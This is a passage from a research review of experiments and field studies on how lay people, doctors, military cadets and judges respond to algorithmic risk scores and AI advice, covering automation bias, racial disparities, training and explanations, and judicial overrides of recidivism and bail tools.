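Lay participants in both experiments also responded differently to the score depending on the defendant's race. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen compared participants who saw the score with those who judged the same defendants without it. When the score was higher than the estimate made without it, participants gave it an average weight of 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. When it was lower, the weights were almost equal, at 0.61 and 0.60. Participants estimated a higher risk than the score for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white ones.

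Part of the difference arose because participants counted the same facts twice. The score already reflected a defendant's earlier arrests and convictions, but participants tended to raise their risk estimates further because of them. Black defendants in the data had longer records on average, so this raised the estimates for them more. A person could do this without thinking about race, and knowledge of the criminal justice system would not prevent it unless she also knew what the score included.

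In Green and Chen's second experiment, the racial gap in the score's influence depended heavily on when participants saw the score. When they saw it immediately and it was higher than the unaided estimate, they gave it a weight of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. When they made their own prediction first, the gap shrank to 0.07. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* used the same two-step procedure and did not find the earlier pattern in departures from the score. Its participants predicted slightly higher risk than the score did for both groups, and the difference was larger for white defendants. None of these experiments included judges or other domain experts, so they cannot show whether professionals would respond more evenly.

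### Biased advice in mental health emergencies

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes an online experiment in which clinicians and lay people received the same biased advice. The researchers recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada and 516 people without clinical expertise. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and decided whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether each man was Black or white, and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

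Some participants decided alone, and others received advice from either a fair language model or one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About 2,000 short example sentences were enough to make the biased model recommend the police much more often for Black and Muslim men. Prescriptive advice recommended the police or medical help. Descriptive advice flagged the call for risk of violence, or displayed nothing when the model detected no such risk. The flag was a yes-or-no signal instead of a risk score, though many agencies reduce scores to similar labels.

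The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A ratio of 1 means the man's identity made no difference. A ratio of 1.5 would raise a 50% chance of a police call to 60%.

| Participants and comparison | No advice | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: Black against white men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim against religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
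| Lay people: Black against white men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Lay people: Muslim against religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four ratios for biased recommendations differ significantly from 1. These recommendations affected clinicians almost as much as lay people, so expertise gave no clear protection. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that the decision was not strictly medical, so the clinicians' training may have been only partly relevant. The summaries also explicitly stated race, which may have made participants wary and hidden a bias they already had.

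Changing the wording from recommendations to flags removed the measurable bias in both groups, but largely because people stopped following the advice. A recommendation to call the police raised the odds of doing so nearly threefold or more in both groups, whichever model it came from. Flags had no significant effect on lay people even when the model was fair, so lay people would also have lost the benefit of good advice.

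Clinicians did seem to distinguish between the two models when they saw flags. A flag from the fair model multiplied their odds of calling the police by 1.57, while a flag from the biased model had no significant effect (odds ratio 0.87). Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model called for the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. Clinicians could have noticed this without seeing a connection with race. The difference between the two odds ratios is only about two standard errors and needs confirmation.

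### Specialists and veterans in diagnosis

Wrong advice should be easier to recognise in diagnosis than in risk scoring, because a doctor can look for a collapsed lung on an X-ray, but nobody can check a file for an offence that hasn't happened yet. Two diagnostic experiments compared doctors with different amounts of relevant expertise, though neither included lay people.

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at such images but have less training in reading them. Each doctor received correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed some of it to an AI system.

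Among the radiologists, 28% got both cases with wrong advice right and another 28% got both wrong. Among the other doctors, 17% got both right and 42% got both wrong. The rest of each group got one right, so accuracy with wrong advice was about 50% for the radiologists and 38% for the other doctors. Gaube and colleagues report that the radiologists did 40% better with correct advice and the other doctors 38% better. If these are percentage points, which fits the individual results best, accuracy with correct advice was about 90% for the radiologists and 75% for the other doctors.

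In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to the standard categories that guide a patient's further care. A supposed AI system suggested the right category for the first ten images, then the wrong one for 12 of the next 40. The radiologists classed as very experienced had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study.

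| Task and group | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: radiologists (138) | about 90% | about 50% |
| Chest X-rays: internal and emergency doctors (127) | about 75% | about 38% |
| Mammograms: inexperienced radiologists (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced radiologists (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms: very experienced radiologists (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

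In the X-ray experiment, the radiologists' lead was about as large with correct advice (15 points) as with wrong advice (12 points). They were better at reading X-rays in general, and wrong advice reduced both groups' accuracy by about the same amount. In the mammogram experiment, the three groups were almost equally accurate with correct advice, but with wrong advice the veterans, of whom there were only five, were more than twice as accurate as the beginners. The veterans weren't simply ignoring the system, or their accuracy would have been similar with correct and wrong advice.

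Neither experiment measured how the same doctors performed without advice, so a doctor who would have missed a diagnosis anyway looks as if the wrong advice misled her. Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Apparent differences between doctors may also be due to chance. Gaube and colleagues class doctors who got both wrong-advice cases wrong as "susceptible" and those who got both right as "critical". But if every radiologist had a 50% chance of getting each case right, a quarter would get both wrong and a quarter both right, close to the actual 28% in each class.

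Doctors' opinions of the advice were also a poor guide to how they used it. The radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses, so an expert who says she distrusts a tool may still be following it.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of the wider literature, found 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect advice. It cites two in which experts were less likely to follow wrong advice and one in which more self-confident people were less likely to follow it. In the juror experiment by Sieck and Arkes, however, overconfident participants neglected a helpful equation.

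### When knowledge of the field helps

An error is easiest to catch when the evidence of it is in a single case. If a tool counts no earlier reports about a family but the file lists four, a worker can catch the error by checking the file. Knowing the field helps her see that the four reports matter, even if she doesn't know that the tool missed them.

A tool can be biased even if none of its individual recommendations looks wrong. Suppose it recommends calling the police for 60% of Black men and 40% of white men in equally dangerous situations. Someone who sees four cases of each has only about a 59% chance of seeing more police recommendations for the Black men. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, even a clinician with long experience would need nearly 200 cases in total, a record of every recommendation and some assurance that the situations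 were comparable.

People can reduce such a pattern without detecting it if they judge each case on other evidence. Lee and colleagues cite research in which Allegheny's hotline workers narrowed the racial gap that the scores alone would have produced. But this only works if the tool hasn't already influenced the evidence people use, as it did in an eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, readers had less reason to search the images. They looked at the cancers less often and for less time, and the typical share they found fell from 71% to 39%.

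Judging a case before seeing the score may help users keep their own view of it. In Green and Chen's second experiment, lay participants who did this made the most accurate final predictions on both tasks, though the gains were small. Their average reward was 0.782 for defendants and 0.813 for loans, compared with 0.774 and 0.802 for participants who saw the score straight away.

Experts also need time to use what they know. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier studies in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too much on decision aids. In the X-ray experiment, wrong advice was especially harmful on two images where the disease lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, places that doctors often overlook. To reject the advice, a doctor had to know about these blind spots and make the effort to examine them. A probation officer faces a similar task if the fact that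 contradicts the score is on page 60 of a long file. None of these experiments gave experts and lay people the same wrong risk scores while varying how long they had to check them, so it is still unknown how much extra time would help each group.

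## Does training in statistics or AI make people better users of a score?

There is little evidence that general training in statistics or AI makes people better at judging cases with a score. Numeracy helps users understand what a score means, but it had no measurable relationship with accuracy in the Catalan experiment. People who know more about AI sometimes accept its advice slightly more often than others and sometimes slightly less often, and this doesn't always help them. Teaching users where a model is unreliable looks more promising, although the evidence for it is also thin.

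### What users need numeracy for

How much arithmetic a user needs depends on the format of the score. Suppose a tool gives the label "high risk" to 70% of defendants who will later be arrested for a violent crime and to 30% of those who won't. A judge who sees the label needs to know the chance that a defendant with that label will be arrested for a violent crime. She might put it at 70%, but that is the chance that a defendant who will be arrested has the label.

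That also depends on how common such arrests are. In the Florida data that Lin and colleagues used, 11% of defendants had a new arrest for violence. Among 1,000 such defendants, 110 would be arrested for violence, and 77 of them would have the label. So would 267 of the other 890. Only 77 of the 344 people with the label, or 22%, would therefore be arrested. In general,

chance of the outcome given the label = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

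where b is the share of all people who have the outcome, s is the share of those people who get the label, and f is the share of everyone else who gets it.

If a tool displays "22%", the judge doesn't have to do this calculation. A frequency, such as "22 of every 100 people with this label", also shows which group the number describes. A label requires more interpretation. Both the domain experts and the data scientists in the Catalan focus groups might take this label to mean a risk well above 22%, though they disagreed about what counts as high.

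Ranks can also mislead. Suppose a tool places a defendant in the riskiest tenth of the same 1,000 people, and that tenth includes 27 of the 110 who will be arrested for violence. His rank sounds alarming, but 73 of the 100 people in his group will not be arrested for violence.

People who know how common an outcome is do not always use that information. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, lay participants who were told the base rate predicted violence less often only after they also received feedback. Practice with real outcomes may therefore help more than a lecture on base rates, although the experiment did not compare people with and without statistical training.

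Numeracy also doesn't enable people to tell when a score is wrong. A highly numerate hotline worker in Pennsylvania could have interpreted one of the faulty scores perfectly and still underestimated the danger to the child.

### Does knowing about AI change how people use advice?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people who know more about AI respond differently to its advice. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military task instead of a risk-scoring one. Participants had to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, whether they attributed it to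 an AI or a human analyst, and whether they described that source as extensively tested or still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to first rise and then fall as knowledge of AI increases. People who know nothing about AI may be wary of it, while those who know a little may overestimate both the technology and their own understanding. People who know a lot should recognise its limits. Horowitz and Kahn link this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves.

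The study measured participants' familiarity with AI (whether they had heard or read about it), experience (programming and using AI applications) and knowledge (two quiz questions). The table shows the predicted chance that participants changed their answer after advice from an AI, with other characteristics held constant.

| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
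|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The right-hand side of this curve is less certain than it looks. The 16% for knowledge is based on few observations, because only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly. The 16% for the combined index describes someone with a score of 1, but the highest score in the summary table was 0.86. At 0.86, the published coefficients give a chance of about 19%, almost the same as for people with no AI background. The fitted curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, and three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so for most participants more background went with slightly more reliance on AI.

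More importantly, changing an answer can be the right decision. If advice is right half the time, it will contradict about half of anyone's first answers. When a participant who is good at recognising aircraft disagrees with the advice, the advice is usually wrong, so she should rarely change her answer. A participant who is bad at it should change his answer more often, because the advice he disagrees with is usually right. The same 20% rate of changing answers could therefore be too high for her and too low for him.

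Horowitz and Kahn do report one result about accuracy, for participants who had identified fewer than three of the five practice aircraft correctly. When these participants changed their answers, those with the least AI background ended up right about 50% of the time, rising to nearly 70% among those with the most. This is the best evidence in the study that knowledge of AI helps people recognise good advice. But it leaves out every case in which participants kept their first answer, so someone who ignored nearly all good advice could still do well on this measure.

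Skill at the task was related to reliance about as strongly as AI background was. Participants who got none of the five practice aircraft right changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% of the time for those who got all five right. Both relationships are correlations, since the researchers did not train anyone in AI. People who can program or follow news about AI may also differ in other ways, such as how carefully they answer surveys.

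### Are military cadets harder to mislead?

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier public survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The academy teaches all cadets about working with AI, and the cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly revised index of AI background, compared with 0.25 for the public.

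The cadets were less likely than the public to follow wrong advice. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, the cadets changed their answer to match a wrong recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the researchers considered only wrong advice and adjusted for several differences between the groups, they estimated rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

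However, the same analysis gives little reason to think the cadets resisted wrong advice better because of their knowledge of AI. If that were the reason, other participants who knew more about AI should also have resisted it better, but Kahn and colleagues found no such relationship. Their model tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier study.

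A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. Since each aircraft was either friendly or hostile, 52% is barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has no good reason to stick to her first answer, and may be sensible to accept advice from a system she believes has been tested extensively. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice accuracy, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

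The groups differed in other ways too. Women made up 28% of the cadets and 57% of the public sample. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were more common. The public came from nine countries. The cadets had military training and expected to use similar systems in their careers, so they may have taken the task more seriously. They earned a little course credit for completing the survey, but nothing extra for correct answers. Age is a less likely explanation, because both groups averaged about 22.

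Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 45.1% of rounds for the public and 44.4% for the cadets. They call this algorithm aversion and conclude that the cadets' training did not reduce it. But these figures appear to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer, so there was nothing to reject. The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds, and about 45% of all rounds came with AI advice, which gives roughly 1,580 easier rounds with advice. The paper's analysis includes 1,592, so it seems to cover all of them.

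If so, a participant who was right, received advice that agreed with her and kept her answer would count as having rejected good advice. This would also explain why the paper counts as many as 718 supposed rejections when the advice was right in only about 800 of the public's rounds. The cadets were probably right more often before seeing the advice, so more of their "rejections" may have been agreement. The similar percentages therefore can't show whether cadets were as reluctant as the public to accept helpful advice.

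The cadets seem to have paid more attention than the public to how reliable a source was supposed to be, a difference that is more relevant to risk scores. They changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from sources that the researchers described as extensively tested, but after only 4.6% from sources still in testing. The public's rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets also responded almost equally to AI and human advice. Paying attention to a source's reliability does not require any special knowledge of AI. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the summary tables give overall rates of changed answers about twice as high as those in the text.

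### Can a short lesson help?

A better way to test training is to teach some participants and compare them with similar people who had no lesson, because comparing people who already differ in training can't show what the training did. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports an experiment of this kind with 249 lay participants. For each multiple-choice question testing logical reasoning, they chose an answer, saw an AI system's answer and could then change their own. They completed six questions, a middle section of four and another six. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six.

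For some participants, the middle section was a tutorial that gave them the correct answers and explained any mistakes they had made. He and colleagues hoped that this would help people who overestimated their own ability, since they may reject advice they need. After each set of six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right.

In the first set of questions, people who overestimated their score adopted the AI's answer in 32% of the cases where they disagreed with it, compared with 53% for people who estimated their score correctly. They also answered fewer questions correctly (45% compared with 61%) and would have done better by copying the AI. He et al. conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI as a result.

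But the way the groups were formed could produce much of this pattern. If everyone guesses that they got four of the six questions right, those who got two right are classed as overestimators and those who got all six right as underestimators, even though they all rated themselves the same. Since following the AI usually improved a participant's score, someone who ignored it would be more likely to score low and be classed as an overestimator. Overestimation could therefore be a result of low reliance as well as a cause of it.

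The results after the tutorial have a similar problem. Participants who had misjudged their first score were off by an average of 1.67 questions before the tutorial and 1.14 after it. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated their score, a change that could easily be chance, and fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated it. He et al. suggest that the tutorial may have made the underestimators too confident.

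Luck could explain both changes. With only six questions, some people in the underestimating group had probably guessed well and some in the overestimating group had guessed badly. Their luck would tend to even out on the next six questions, moving their accuracy toward the average with or without a tutorial. People chosen because their self-estimates were wrong would also tend to estimate better the second time.

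A fairer test compares people who had the tutorial with people who answered the same four middle questions without feedback. He and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups in accuracy or reliance on the final set of questions. The tutorial may also have made the AI look less accurate than it was, because the AI was right on only two of the tutorial's four questions (50%), compared with 67% in the rest of the experiment. People who see their own mistakes but also come to underestimate the AI could end up no better at judging how much to rely on its advice.

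The randomised trial *Trust or Verify?* was designed to compare how well doctors with AI training diagnose patients when given correct or incorrect advice from a language model. It can show whether wrong advice misleads these doctors, but not whether their training protects them, because it has no untrained doctors to compare them with.

### Do explanations help people use a risk score?

Developers often add explanations to a score so that users can judge whether to accept it. The invented model from the beginning of this reference can illustrate two common kinds. It starts at −2 and adds 0.7 for a pending charge and 0.4 for each earlier conviction. The person in the earlier example has a pending charge, two convictions and a risk of 38%.

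Feature attribution shows how much each fact moves a prediction away from the average. Suppose 30% of people have a pending charge and the average person has one conviction. The average total is then −2 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = −1.39. This person's pending charge adds 0.7 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.49 to the average, and his extra conviction adds 0.4. Together they raise the total from −1.39 to −0.5. The user would see that both facts raise his risk, the pending charge slightly more.

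A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to be different for the model to give another result. If a tool labels any risk above 30% "high", the explanation for a person with that label could be that his risk would be 23% without his pending charge, or 21% with the charge but no convictions. In either case, he would not get the label.

*Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) compared these two kinds of explanation with a plain risk score. The 559 lay participants each judged 30 American defendants from the COMPAS data. Some saw no score, some saw only the score, and others saw the score with one of four explanations. The "selective" explanations used fewer facts than the others. The table shows how much of the gap between unaided participants and the model each group closed.

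| What participants saw | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Score only | 56% |
| Score and full feature attribution | 54% |
| Score and selective feature attribution | 47% |
| Score and varied counterfactuals | 45% |
| Score and selective counterfactuals | 38% |

Every group did better than participants without a score, but none of the explanations improved on the plain score. Most groups that saw an explanation rated it moderately to very useful. People who rated their explanation more useful did not predict more accurately.

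The varied counterfactuals did help in one situation. When the score was high for someone who did not reoffend, or low for someone who did, participants with these explanations predicted better than those who saw only the score. This may well be because they relied less on the score in general, since they closed less of the gap overall. Relying less on the score would improve predictions when it pointed the wrong way and worsen them when it pointed the right way, even if participants had not become better at recognizing a misleading score, as agencies want human overseers to do.

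Participants' general ideas about AI also influenced how they used the score. In every group that saw the model's score, participants lowered it more for Black defendants than for white defendants, and the difference was larger with explanations than without. Green and Chen found the opposite. One participant wrote that they had assumed the algorithm contained some racism and had adjusted the scores accordingly. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that public debate about biased algorithms may have made people more wary.

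Such wariness may be reasonable, because arrest data can reflect biased policing. But participants had no evidence about this model, which the researchers had found to be well calibrated. Someone who has heard that risk scores are often biased still doesn't know which way a given score is wrong, or by how much, so applying a fixed correction could make an accurate score worse.

Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with machine learning and criminal justice, but they do not report whether people familiar with either field used explanations better. Background could easily make a difference. Suppose an explanation showed the negative coefficient for a violent offence in the Catalan study's regression. A prison psychologist might reject the score as absurd, while a data scientist could attribute the coefficient to overlapping items and accept the score too readily.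 Despite their expertise, neither could tell from the explanation alone whether this prisoner's score was too low.

### Understanding a model or knowing where it fails

People without technical training can learn how a model works in general. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, built interactive displays of the trade-offs in predicting reoffending. For instance, a model that flags fewer people who would not reoffend will usually miss more people who would. Making error rates more equal between racial groups can also increase the total number of errors. In an online experiment, the displays significantly improved non-experts' understanding of these trade-offs. Almost half of the participants also changed how much they trusted prediction algorithms, some trusting them more and others less.

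Understanding that fewer false alarms mean more missed reoffenders is useful when an agency chooses a tool or decides what level of risk should count as high. It is less useful to a probation officer with a single case, because she can't work out from it whether the person in front of her is one of the reoffenders the tool would miss.

A user would get more help from knowing which cases the tool handles badly. In research cited by He and colleagues, Chiang and colleagues gave people a brief lesson explaining that a model may perform differently on different data. Afterwards, people relied less on the model when it made predictions about data unlike its training data. This is better evidence for training than the tutorial on logic questions, because the lesson reduced reliance where the model was likely to be wrong.

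Information about a tool's weaknesses does not always change what people do. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) describes an online experiment in which participants could usually do the task correctly without help. They still followed wrong recommendations from a system, even when they saw that its confidence was very low and had the expertise to understand this. They did, however, reject wrong recommendations more often than correct ones.

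A warning may be easier to act on if it includes what to check. The Catalan screening tool, for example, more often misses self-harm among women and people under 30. A psychologist who knows this can question a young woman more carefully even if her score is low, without knowing how the algorithm works. But someone with statistical training has to find the weakness first, because it shows up only in the records of many prisoners.

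## Do the differences found in experiments hold in real institutions?

No field study has given domain experts, data scientists and lay people the same real decisions, so nobody knows whether the differences between these groups would hold at work. In field studies, judges often depart from a tool's recommendation, sometimes because they expect a different outcome and sometimes because they have other goals, such as sparing young defendants. The results of these overrides vary widely, even among judges in the same court using the same tool.

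### Why online participants are weak stand-ins

In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) had each participant on Mechanical Turk read short descriptions of 40 people sentenced in Pennsylvania courts. For each person, participants estimated the chance of rearrest within three years and gave a yes-or-no prediction. They learned the outcomes of the first 14 cases. In the other 26, they saw a score from a model with an AUC of about 0.70.

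About 900 of the 1,438 people who tried the survey failed an attention check, a description that openly stated the right answer. The remaining 531 spent an average of 15 seconds on each assessment, with a median of 10. Excluding second looks at the same case, which were quicker, the median was about 12 seconds, far too short to read a probation file.

More time might not have helped participants with such short descriptions. Those who spent longer on the survey were somewhat more accurate, but mainly because the very fastest did badly. Correct predictions took no longer on average than wrong ones. A real file contains more information, so careful reading may help more there than in an experiment with short descriptions.

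The two types of answer also conflicted. When participants put the chance of rearrest below 50%, they still predicted a rearrest 26% of the time, although the bonus scheme gave them no reason to. Counting every probability above 50% as a "yes", as Lin and colleagues did, would have given nearly the same overall accuracy as the actual yes-or-no answers (59% compared with 58%). But it would have lowered the false positive rate from 49% to 41%, making participants look less prone to false alarms than they were.

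How much people appear to rely on a score depends just as much on which type of answer is measured. Participants who made an initial prediction gave the score a substantial average weight of 0.37 but changed only 10% of their yes-or-no answers.

Online experiments can also produce conflicting results. Green and Chen found that participants responded differently to scores for Black and white defendants, and that making an initial prediction slightly improved the final one. Fogliato and colleagues later found neither effect. Some differences that researchers attribute to lay people may therefore depend on a particular study's design.

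### Predictions are not decisions

Judges also do something different from what these participants did. Fogliato and colleagues had the real sentencing decisions for the same population, and people convicted of drug offences show the contrast clearly:

| Drug offences | Felony | Misdemeanour |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrest rate | 47% | 45% |
| Participants predicted rearrest | 66% | 59% |
| Judges imposed incarceration | 68% | 21% |

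Judges incarcerated people convicted of felonies at more than three times the rate of the other group, although the risk was almost the same in both. Across all offences, each step up Pennsylvania's offence gravity scale raised the odds of incarceration by 63% among people with similar records, but raised the odds that a participant would predict a rearrest by only 5%.

Recruiting judges for the same experiment would not remove this problem. Fogliato and colleagues would not be surprised if judges made much the same predictions as their participants. They have not shown this, but if it is true, the main weakness of these studies is the task rather than the participants.

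Risk scores can also change how people weigh risk against other considerations, according to a laboratory study by Green and Chen (2021) that Lee and colleagues cite. This can undermine a policy's aims even when predictions become more accurate. For example, suppose a judge normally detains defendants only if she puts their risk above 40%, because she also cares about their jobs and families. A prominent score could focus her attention on risk, so that she starts detaining anyone above 30%. Her estimates may be more accurate, but she would detain more people, even if the agency introduced the score to reduce detention.

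### How much a score changes real decisions

Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny and fraud offences in July 2002. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, used court records to study its effects. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for facts such as age, employment and earlier convictions. If the total is below a cut-off, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommends an alternative punishment, such as probation instead of jail. The state originally chose the cut-off to pick out the 25% of eligible people with the lowest risk. Judges can find the score further back in the worksheets, but it only ranks people and doesn't give a probability.

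People just above and just below the cut-off have almost the same risk, so a difference in their sentences shows the effect of the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative punishment.

The tool did not reduce incarceration overall, because shorter sentences for people with low scores were offset by longer sentences for people with high scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

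Kentucky made release without money bail the default for defendants whose risk scores were low or moderate. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, a summary of a brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018), reports that the release rate for these defendants rose only from 63% to 67%. The median judge released 37% of them without money bail, overruling the default about two thirds of the time.

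Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, nevertheless found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases in Kentucky. Her natural experiment relied on judges receiving recommendations in some cases but not others. An effect this large in borderline cases can still be small overall. For example, if one case in five is borderline and a recommendation raises lenient decisions in those cases from 30% to 40%, an increase of a third, the overall rate rises by only 2 percentage points.

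Albright's explanation is that judges face less blame for a mistake when they followed a recommendation. If a judge releases a man who then commits a serious crime, she can point out that the tool recommended release. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that wrongly releasing someone has larger consequences for a judge than wrongly detaining someone. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders was designed only to permit longer sentences, yet sentences for this group fell on average after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political criticism for being lenient. Participants in an online experiment don't need this protection, so the experiment would miss this reason for following a score.

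The most direct way to test whether a score changes judges' decisions is to show it to them in randomly selected cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Imai and colleagues, analyses preliminary data from the first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-item pretrial checklist. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the published version, providing the checklist had little overall effect on judges' decisions or defendants' later behaviour.

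Following the checklist's recommendations more closely would not necessarily have improved judges' decisions, because Imai and colleagues' first results suggest that the recommendations may be harsher than necessary. Consistent with this, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that judges deciding without the checklist made fewer errors about reoffending than the checklist did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

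### Overrides that follow other goals

Virginia's judges departed from the tool's recommendations most consistently when defendants were young. Youth adds many points to a risk score because young people reoffend more often, but courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less culpable. After Virginia adopted the tool, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older ones. Using a simulation, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the gap between younger and older defendants would have grown by 15 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation.

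These judges may have known that the young defendants were likely to reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) call the departures "suggestive of alternative objectives". The departures could also be mistakes if judges underestimate the risk that young people pose, and researchers cannot rule that out from sentencing records, which do not include judges' own estimates of risk. If judges wrote down the risk as a percentage before sentencing, researchers could tell the two explanations apart. A judge who puts a 19-year-old's risk at 60% and still chooses probation is pursuing another goal, while one who puts it at 20% may be making a prediction error.

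Studies that treat every such decision as a bad prediction overstate judges' errors. Stevenson and Doleac raise this objection to earlier research, including the study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a simulated algorithm did better than bail judges. The objection is weaker for bail, where judges in many places must by law consider only risk. But Stevenson and Doleac expect that reluctance to jail young people influences bail judges too.

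Some overrides have practical causes. The Equal Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy organisation, reports in its account of the Virginia study that some judges had no training in the tool and others had no diversion programmes available. A judge in a county without drug treatment places may agree that a defendant is low-risk and still have nowhere to send him. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judicial resistance to a risk tool, reports that Virginia's judges also varied greatly in how well they understood risk assessment.

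Some choices recorded as the judge's in the sentencing records were also made by other people. About 88% of Virginia's felony convictions come from guilty pleas, often after a prosecutor and a defence lawyer have agreed on a sentence. The lawyers know the risk score while they negotiate. The judge must approve the sentence, but a judge's apparent override may have begun with the prosecutor.

Overrides sometimes differ by race, which neither public safety nor leniency toward the young can explain. In Kentucky, judges overrode the lenient bail default more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones (Albright 2019, cited by Lee and colleagues). In Virginia, racial disparities did not detectably change statewide, but they grew in the courts where the score had the most influence, partly because judges were more lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black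 defendants with the same scores. Researchers may lack some relevant facts about these cases, but no accepted goal of sentencing justifies punishing someone more harshly because of their race.

### Which judges improve on the algorithm?

Overrides are easier to assess when the law allows only one goal. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. These judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, defined as missing court or being arrested again before trial. They receive a report with two scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant.

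A judge can override the tool because she ranks defendants differently from it or because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of those she releases commit misconduct. If she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores instead, the misconduct rate might have been 16%. Her disagreement with the ranking therefore raised it by 2 percentage points. If a strict judge detains more people than the tool recommends, but always those with the highest scores, the difference is zero.

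Outcomes are missing for detained defendants here too, but the court's rota helps because it assigns defendants to judges almost at random. For example, if judges who release 80% of defendants below a certain score see misconduct among 14% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it among 15%, a straight line through these two points gives 16% for a judge who releases everyone in the group. The researchers made such estimates for many scores, using the real release and misconduct rates.

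On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random whom to override.

The better judges and the other judges overrode the tool at similar rates and for defendants with similar recorded facts, so the difference in their performance probably came from how they used private information. To test this, the researchers trained models to imitate the judges from the recorded facts, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done. The better judges outperformed the model that imitated them, while the other judges did worse than their model, which suggests that the other judges were adding noise.

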